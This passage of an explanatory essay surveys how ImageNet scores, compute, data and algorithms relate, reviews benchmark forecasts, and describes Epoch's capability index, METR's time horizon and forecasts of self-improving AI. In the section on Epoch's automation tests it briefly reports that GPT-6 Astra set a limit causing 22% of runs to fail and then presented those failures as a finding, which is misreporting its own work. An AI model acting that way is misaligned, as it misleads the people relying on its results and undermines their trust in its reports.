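| | The score reflects success | Partly; it can punish a correct answer and reward a labeller's mistake |

Rankings change less than percentages at each step, and Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. The difficulty model helps to explain why. In that model, harder photographs lower every program's score without changing the programs' relative skill, so the ranking stays the same.

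This only works if the same things are difficult for every program. When Volkov and colleagues used their boxes to cut out each object and show it without its surroundings, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0%. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about pictures, fell only from 75.4% to 59.7% and ended up ahead. Volkov and colleagues think EVA-02's accuracy fell further because it had trained on whole photographs rather than small, tight crops. So even when the ranking of networks trained in the same way is stable, a comparison between different kinds of program may not be.

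Hardt's claim that models that do better on ImageNet also do better elsewhere is too strong for the same reason, and Fang and colleagues' results on practical datasets are direct evidence against it. The claim best fits the large advances of the contest years. Rankings are much less reliable among the later networks, where the leads are small and corrected labels can nearly erase them.

Differences in training data also complicate recent comparisons. Nearly all the leading contest entries learned from the same 1.28 million photographs, so a higher score pointed to a better method. Newer models learn from huge collections of web material, which may include pictures much like the test images. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

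## What drove the gains: computing power, data and algorithms

A plot of ImageNet scores by date shows when programs improved but not why. Between AlexNet and the records of the 2020s, researchers invented better network designs, used far more computing power and, after the contest ended, trained on far more photographs. Several studies try to separate these causes. They measure computing power as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network, and data as the number of training photographs. They attribute the remaining gains to better algorithms, which include network designs, training methods and choices of network size.

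### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held the score fixed and measured how the cost of reaching it changed. Their target was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which came to 79.1% when they trained the network themselves. They took freely available versions of later networks, trained them on ImageNet, and stopped counting when each one matched AlexNet:

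training compute = operations per photograph × photographs per pass × passes through the training set

Every network learned from the same photographs, so extra data cannot explain a drop in the computation needed. Faster chips cannot explain it either, because the formula counts operations instead of hours.

The table combines their results with figures from OpenAI, the AI company where they both worked. A teraflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day at a trillion operations per second.

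| Network | Year | Training compute (teraflop/s-days) | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3.1 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 0.71 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 0.28 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 0.15 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.12 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 0.069 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

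A 44-fold fall over 84 months is log₂(44) ≈ 5.5 halvings, or one about every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown give the interval as 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, would have cut the cost by a factor of 11.

The figure of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have lowered the figure to 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the later networks' weight adjustments shrank during training. After this change, those networks often needed two to four times less computing power by this measure, with no meaningful difference in their final accuracy.

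Measuring the compute needed to reach a low target also leaves out gains in the highest accuracy networks can reach. A small VGG network ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took more compute to reach every level of accuracy along the way, so it scores worse on this measure. AlexNet's own advance is also left out, because it is the starting point. Hernandez and Brown think that reaching a score for the first time often takes a bigger advance than reaching it later with less compute, so they expect 44 to be an underestimate.

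OpenAI also tried one higher target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, and reported that the training compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months. This was close to the rate for the lower target, which reassured the researchers that the choice of target mattered little. But OpenAI's table lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the EfficientNet that matched it, a 23-fold drop, so one of these numbers must be wrong. A 23-fold drop would put the halving time at about a year.

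The measure also leaves out the computing power used in research. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search that trained many candidate networks, but the measure counts only the final training run.

### How much compute a better score takes

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and finding names in text. Many of the papers gave no details of their computing, so the team used two measures: the number of operations in one pass through the network, and the total capacity of the chips multiplied by the time they ran.

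Theory suggests that the compute needed to train a deep network grows with at least the fourth power of the improvement in performance. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many. Deep networks tend to work well when they have more weights than examples, so the network has to grow fourfold too. Training compute depends on the size of the network times the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 times the compute.

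In practice, gains on ImageNet required much more computing power. Thompson and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the operations per pass and found a slope of −0.11, so compute grew as about the ninth power of the factor by which the error fell.

| Estimate | Power | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16× |
| ImageNet, operations per pass | 9 (95% interval 7 to 13.9) | 512× (128× to 15,000×) |
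| ImageNet, total chip use | about 14 | about 16,000× |

Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress along these lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". Noisy Student, the record holder at the time, had a top-1 error of 11.6% and trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's chips. With their exponent of 14, lowering that error to 5% would take (11.6 / 5)¹⁴, or about 130,000 times as much chip use, so the same chips would have to run for about 2,100 years. With their exponent of 9, the time falls to 32 years, so the forecast depends heavily on which exponent is used.

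Since then, the record has improved with less computing than this predicts. CoCa reached an error of 9.0% in 2022 after about five days on 2,048 chips, or 1.7 times as many chip-days as Noisy Student. A fourteenth-power relation between error and computing predicts 35 times as much computing, so CoCa's chips would have had to be about 20 times as fast as Noisy Student's to make up the difference. This compares only two networks, and CoCa also had more data. An error of 5% is no longer a sensible target, since Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong.

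But the forecast was conditional. Thompson and colleagues said that progress would require much more efficient methods, so a network that does better than their trend line is consistent with that view.

The exponents probably overstate the effect of compute. Later networks tended to have both more compute and better algorithms, and a line that relates error to compute alone cannot separate the two effects. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their ImageNet analysis, they found that three years of better algorithms had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. This implies that the compute needed to reach a given error rate halved every 11 months.

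### Estimating all three causes together

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended Thompson and colleagues' ImageNet data and estimated the effects of compute, data and algorithms in one model:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(photographs)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Compute and photographs are measured as multiples of the amounts AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The terms that include the year represent algorithms, because they raise accuracy without more compute or data.

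The model gives AlexNet a top-1 accuracy of 61% (0.709 × 0.856). Either ten times the compute or two years of improvements in algorithms would raise this to 66%. Because the model multiplies the two parts, a low value for either limits accuracy. With 2012 algorithms and ImageNet's training photographs, accuracy could not exceed 86%, however much compute a team used.

The halving time follows from the coefficients. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln(2) = 0.107. A year of progress therefore raises C as much as about 1.5 doublings of compute, so the compute needed for a given C halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data and got an average halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40. Algorithms would cut the necessary compute by 90% a year at the fast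 end of that interval and by 28% a year at the slow end.

Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lies well inside the interval. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference between 9 and 16 months partly to the low target in the earlier study, but their own figures don't support this. Their model gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, which is about AlexNet's level, and 6.7 months for 80%. The target becomes important only near the top of the range. For 88%, the halving time drops to 0.7 months because early methods would have needed almost unlimited compute to reach that accuracy. The difference between the two estimates may just reflect how uncertain both are.

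Dividing the credit between the causes is harder than estimating each effect, because the answer depends on the order in which they are added. In the model, giving AlexNet ten times the compute adds 5.8 points, and four years of better algorithms then add 8.6. If the algorithms improve first, they add 10.4 points and the extra compute adds 4.0. Erdil and Besiroglu average each cause's contribution over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. In this example, algorithms get 66% of the credit and compute gets 34%.

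| From | To | Algorithms (%) | Compute (%) | Data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65 | 35 | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42 | 44 | 15 |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31 | 47 | 22 |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25 | 50 | 25 |

During the contest years, better algorithms contributed most of the gain. For later networks, trained on much larger outside datasets, compute contributed more than algorithms, and data also made a noticeable contribution. The model assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, because there were too few early networks to test anything else. It also uses the calendar year to measure algorithmic progress, so its estimate for algorithms includes every other change it doesn't count separately, such as cleaner training data or more careful tuning.

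Erdil and Besiroglu describe more direct evidence that algorithms alone can produce large gains. Karpathy took a 1989 network that read handwritten digits and added modern techniques one at a time. He cut its errors by more than half with no extra data or compute.

### Why curves in different fields rose together

Clark had noticed vision, sound and games improving at the same time. Growing compute is one likely reason, because every field can use it. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and divided the history into three periods: before deep learning, deep learning, and very large models. They describe compute as a factor that influences every field and has been "astonishingly regular over time".

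Hernandez and Brown cite an earlier OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law accounts for a factor of only about 8. The remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from spending more money and running more chips at once. They multiplied the 300,000 by the 25-fold saving that algorithms had brought by 2018, and estimated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times more "effective" compute than in 2012. They call this calculation speculative, since it applies a saving measured on ImageNet to systems that play games and translate text.

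Steady growth in one input can produce straight lines on a log scale in many fields. If compute grows tenfold every year and halving the error takes 2ᵏ times the compute, the error is multiplied by the same factor, 10^(−1/k), each year. With Thompson and colleagues' exponents for total chip use, the error would fall by about 15% a year on ImageNet, 26% in question answering and 4–5% in object detection. These rates are only illustrations, because tenfold growth is their estimate for the most advanced systems of 2012 to 2019, and the compute used for ImageNet networks probably grew more slowly.

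Shared algorithms could have the same effect, and Sevilla and colleagues' data cannot rule that out. Hernandez and Brown found that algorithms improved faster in translation than in vision. In 2017 the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched an English-to-French system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved about every six months.

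### Recent estimates for language models

Most newer studies concern language models, and their estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a yearly fall of about sixfold. The institute's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

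*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* bases its estimate on a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, much as Hernandez and Brown did. The estimate also includes improvements in the training that follows a model's initial training on text. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determine the result. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. AlexNet's 28 nearly useless extra passes over its training data inflated Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving in the same way.

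The gains may also have come in a few large steps. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws on a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives most weight to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer. Another gain came in 2022, when researchers corrected their rule for how large a model should be for a given amount of compute.

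The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with the amount of compute, which makes it hard to divide the gains into separate shares for compute and algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a new design saves 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If a company discovers the design while its runs are small and measures the saving after its runs have grown, most of the "algorithmic" gain depends on the extra compute. Davidson proposes testing old and new algorithms at the older, smaller scale. He thinks the bias is small if companies measure their progress every few months, but it could be large in studies that span a decade, such as those of ImageNet.

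### Kaplan's statement

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, released figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on how well successive Claude models predict text. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in the abilities of AI models in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

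Kaplan can see data that outsiders cannot, so his judgement carries weight. But a limit of 10²⁶ operations doesn't show how much compute grew below it. A company could go from 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁵, a 90-fold increase, without crossing it. Without a figure for each model, nobody outside Anthropic can do an analysis like Erdil and Besiroglu's. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company has called since June 2026 for safety rules on large AI developers to apply from 10²⁵ operations, while laws in California and New York use 10²⁶.

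The statement also covers only recent years. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would still use about 200 million times as much compute. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments as well as the final training run.

Part of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Reinforcement learning takes compute too, so these figures don't show how much of the rise came from better methods and how much from more training.

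OpenAI's earlier models show the same pattern. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at prediction before reinforcement learning, but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's index. Since early 2026, however, the errors of OpenAI's models in predicting a fixed sample of computer code have fallen about seven times faster than in previous years, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Radar Digital reports that gains on measures of the models' general ability did not speed up as much. Neither the text-prediction curve nor a plot of ImageNet scores shows what caused the improvement.

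### When one input slows

The ImageNet contest's training set did not grow from 2012 to 2017, while other inputs did. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, that training set would have limited accuracy to about 87% in 2017, even with unlimited compute. In 2021 the best networks trained without outside data scored about 87%, while networks that learned from billions of outside pictures passed 90%. Someone who extended the earlier trend line without knowing that the training set was fixed would have had no reason to expect the limit, or to expect that outside data would raise accuracy beyond it.

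Compute depends on budgets as well as chips, and budgets cannot grow 40,000-fold every six years. Suppose training compute quadruples each year and better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months. Effective compute then grows about tenfold a year. If spending levelled off and chips improved only at the pace of Moore's law, effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. That figure ranges from 2-fold to 15-fold across Erdil and Besiroglu's interval for algorithms, so a forecast for this scenario depends mainly on the least certain number. A similar uncertainty affects GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which examines whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress with a fixed amount of compute. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in its answer.

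Even this calculation is too simple, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a rough formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this formula, doubling researchers' output with fixed compute for experiments makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. If that is roughly right, slower growth in compute would also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

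## Forecasts from score trends and measures that combine benchmarks

A trend plot is most useful if the trend continues, and the direct way to test that is to record a forecast and check it later. In January 2017, Miles Brundage, who had collected measurements of AI progress with Jack Clark, published a list of forecasts for the year, with his confidence in each.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

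Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, judged eleven of them true or false.

| Forecast for 2017 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| A program matches an earlier one on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | True |
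| Scores above 120% of human level in Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes | 60% | True |
| No person beats AlphaGo over five games | 90% | True |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True |
| Score above 120% of human level on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
| Impressive transfer learning | 70% | False |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False |
| A top-three StarCraft program uses deep learning | 60% | False |

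On the Atari scale, 100% is the professional games tester's score. Brundage had plotted the best mean and median scores across several dozen games, extended the trends by eye, and chosen ranges wide enough to allow for different growth rates. The same method had worked the year before, when he predicted a median of 190–250% for the end of 2016. One new result was near the bottom of that range and another was near the top.

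Brundage graded his forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who gives every forecast 50% scores 0.25. Brundage reported a score of 0.22, but that figure includes a twelfth forecast, about which methods would help transfer learning, that he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21.

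The three forecasts of Atari score ranges average 0.12. The other eight forecasts average 0.245, hardly better than saying 50% every time. Brundage also concluded that his forecasts from numerical trends did better than those based on expert opinion or on how fashionable a topic was. But the sample is tiny, and one program, Ape-X, settled both median forecasts with a score of 434%.

Ape-X also used far more computing power than earlier programs. The best median score Brundage knew of from a program with computing power similar to theirs was Rainbow's 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped him judge the results, thought that none of the three score forecasts would have come true with computing power held constant. Counting them as false would raise their average from 0.12 to 0.45. The original forecasts did not require constant computing power, so it is fair to count them as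 true, but Brundage had successfully predicted the combined effect of better methods and more computing power.

Montezuma's Revenge shows the limits of forecasting from the trend in a median score. The median depends on the game whose score falls in the middle, so it can keep rising while programs fail at the hardest games. Brundage had seen scores near the human level on Montezuma's Revenge and expected them to go higher. One run of a 2016 program had passed 120% of the human level, but nobody could reproduce that result reliably.

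Brundage had no scores to extrapolate for transfer learning, the use of what a program learned on one task to do another. He defined success as something experts would find "really impressive", and the expert he asked saw plenty of progress but no single result that qualified. For speech, he had relied too much on one optimistic expert. He overestimated progress in all four of his errors, though he pointed out that some of his forecasts had no upper limit and so could not have underestimated it.

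### Forecasts for language benchmarks

Four years later, professional forecasters made the opposite mistake. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through the prediction company Hypermind. Two of the forecasts were for the best scores by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

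| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Actual best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |

When the forecasters started, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. They expected it to rise by about 6 points in a year, but it rose by 43. They had not expected scores to reach about 52% until 2025. Most of the gain came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text.

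Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, with slow gains near zero, fast gains in the middle and slow gains near the ceiling, which helps explain the miss on MATH. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, citing a 2024 study by David Owen of Epoch AI, states that forecasting is especially hard before the steep part begins. At 6.9%, MATH was still on the early, flat part, and its past scores didn't show how soon the steep part would come. The forecasters came much closer on MMLU, which was already in the middle of its range.

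Owen measured how predictable such scores are. He fitted curves to the results of smaller language models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 points for individual tasks. His results fit Brundage's experience with Atari, where the average across games was easier to predict than the score on one hard game. But Owen predicted scores from training compute, so anyone forecasting scores for a particular year would also have to guess how much compute developers will use by then.

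### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Even a good forecast for one benchmark is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to establish a long trend. Earlier plots such as Clark's dealt with this by showing a separate line for each benchmark. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind proposed combining the lines into one.

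Their method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each AI model one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-shaped curve connects them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

As before, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope measures how sharply scores rise around that point as ability increases. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can answer one can answer most of them.

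WinoGrande, a test in which models choose between two words to fill a gap in a sentence, makes an easy example because the researchers fixed its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. They estimated GPT-4's ability at 1.60, so its predicted score is

σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·⁶) ≈ 83%

The next table adds two later models and an invented harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3.

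| Model | Ability | Predicted score on WinoGrande (%) | Predicted score on the harder test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.60 | 83 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 88 | 17 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2.65 | 93 | 61 |

The last two models score almost the same on WinoGrande, but their scores on the harder test are clearly different. If a new model takes only the harder test and scores 50%, its ability must be 2.5, which puts it just below GPT-5 and implies a score of about 92% on WinoGrande. Models that have never taken the same test can therefore be placed on one scale, as long as other models have taken both tests.

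None of the values are known in advance, so a computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because the abilities of these models would have been hard to estimate.

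The numbers have no natural unit. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would produce the same predictions, so one benchmark has to serve as an anchor. An ability of 0 corresponds to an expected score of 50% on WinoGrande, not to a complete lack of ability, although a model could get 50% by tossing a coin. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high, because nearly every model in the data scored close to zero on them.

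The best model's score at each date rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula doesn't use dates or compute figures, so the researchers did not build this linear trend into the method.

Ho and colleagues also tested the line on past data, starting the forecast in September 2024 to make the test as unfavourable as possible. Just after that date, companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and every model that advanced the frontier from then on was of this kind. The forecast would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. That is a fairly good result under the circumstances, but the test covers only one year and one change of method.

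### Epoch's index since 2025

Epoch AI now publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it says is built from 41 benchmarks. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. As a rough check on this trend, extending it from GPT-5's score at its release in August 2025 gives about 168 for November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, which is about five months ahead of the trend. They describe the score as just one data point, but the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also ahead of the trend. Mercor (2026), a company that sells data and evaluations to AI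 developers, published test results for GPT-6 Astra on September 8, when the trend line was at about 165.

Small differences on the index can be misleading, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in one Epoch publication and 169 in a later one, a difference equal to two or three months of progress at the recent pace. A calculation method introduced in November 2026 helps by giving the probability that one model is better than another. It gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

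It is harder to tell whether progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two lines fit the data best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures about as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* offers another explanation, which is that the measures share a fault. Developers train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, and researchers design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do. If reasoning training happened to suit the kind of question that benchmarks contain, every measure built from them would start rising faster in the same year. Agreement between three measures is weak evidence against this explanation, because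 all three would have the fault.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that people already understand. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gathers tasks, most of them in software, and times skilled people on them. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = σ(s × log₂(h / t))

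Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and s is the steepness of the curve. This is the same S-shaped curve as in Ho and colleagues' method, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the models' scores.

For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 0.6 has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, because h / t is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A 30-minute task is a quarter as long, so the base-2 logarithm is 2 and the chance rises to σ(0.6 × 2) ≈ 77%. An eight-hour task is four times as long, so the logarithm is −2 and the chance drops to 23%. The two hours refer to a person's working time, and the model itself may need a few minutes.

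METR first estimated in 2025 that the horizon had been doubling about every 7 months, with signs that the doubling time had dropped to about 4 months in 2024. For 2026, METR revised its tasks, adding longer ones and removing some that were flawed. With the new tasks, estimated growth since 2024 was roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because few of METR's tasks were that long, so the data could hardly distinguish a model that can do a day's work from one that can do two weeks' work. Although the time scale has no upper limit, this measure can still saturate because the set of tasks is limited.

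The two scales fit each other well. Ho and colleagues matched their ability numbers to METR's results and found

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, which has an ability of 2.65, the fit predicts a time horizon of about three hours, not far from METR's figure. The fit accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. Using SWE-bench Verified to predict the horizon was worse than using no benchmark, even though METR's tasks are also mostly software.

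Under this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year doubles the horizon about every 4.1 months. Long forecasts are fragile because the formula is so steep that an error of 0.1 in ability changes the horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and gave the matching horizon as 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are probably weeks of round-the-clock work, since putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks round the clock but 48 weeks at 40 hours a week.

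### Is there one ability behind the scores?

A single scale is based on the assumption that models that do better on one benchmark generally do better on others. If that were exactly true, one common factor would explain all the scores, much as some psychologists use general intelligence to explain people's results on different mental tests.

Much of the evidence points to a strong common factor behind benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues' formula gives each model only one number, but it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, which found that two factors explain most of the variation. One matches the general scale, and Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it describes a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models, strong at coding but weak at vision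 and mathematics.

These figures probably make the common factor look stronger than it is. The data cover several years, and newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will rise together even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. Comparing models from the same few months is a stricter test, and the common factor looks weaker there. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate indexes for the two subjects.

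| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead on the overall index but three points behind in software, so someone who used the overall index to choose a model for writing programs would pick the wrong one.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work show a larger gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, researchers gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could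 not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

The November round included their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found them 17 points apart, at 65% and 82%. Neither met the standard for employees on any task. On a benchmark like the invented one above, with a slope of 3, those two scores would correspond to an ability gap of about 0.3, or half a year of progress.

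With so few tasks, some of the 17 points could be luck. If the 11 tasks count equally, failing one completely instead of doing it perfectly lowers the average by 9 points. The tasks also come from a single employer. Even so, the result is a good reason to treat the index as a summary of benchmark performance and to test models separately on the job in question. It is weaker evidence about the long trend, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored far higher than any model had a month earlier.

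### Forecasts of self-improving AI

The most important use of these trends is to predict when AI could take over AI research. Clark had concluded from his early graphs that AI was a general-purpose technology. In May 2026, he estimated a 60% chance of self-improving AI by the end of 2028.

The next table uses the time horizon to show how much such a forecast depends on the growth rate. It extends METR's figure for GPT-5 to the end of 2028 at each of the three doubling times given above.

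| Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2028 | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 130 hours | 3 weeks |
| 4.1 months | 2,300 hours | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 5,900 hours | 3 years |

If AI research consists mostly of projects that take a person a few weeks, each of the three rows would be enough for models to do much of it, at least half the time. If it depends on judgement that researchers build up over years, perhaps only the last row would be. We can't tell from the trend which of these is right, or derive the figure of 60% from it. Clark was forecasting a new ability, as Brundage did with transfer learning, and had to judge how the scores relate to it. That makes his forecast less certain than one that only extends a score trend, but the error could go either way, since Brundage expected too much and Steinhardt's forecasters expected far too little.

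The usual objection to extending any of these trend lines is that scores won't keep rising unless something drives the gains. Ho and colleagues mention that growth in compute may slow down, but also that AI could speed up the research that improves it. By late 2026, there was some evidence that AI was doing so.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) used access to internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The headline of Linford (2026), *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, doesn't mention that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

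Public scores alone would have been weak support for such a claim. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two or three months. But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. METR's access to internal evidence therefore strengthens the claim considerably. However, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

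A doubled rate of improvement also does not mean that Anthropic's models can do research alone. People could be choosing the projects and checking the results while AI does the coding in between. But the faster rate does weaken the argument that progress must slow when budgets stop growing, because some of the progress now comes from the models' own work.

### Which tasks the measures include

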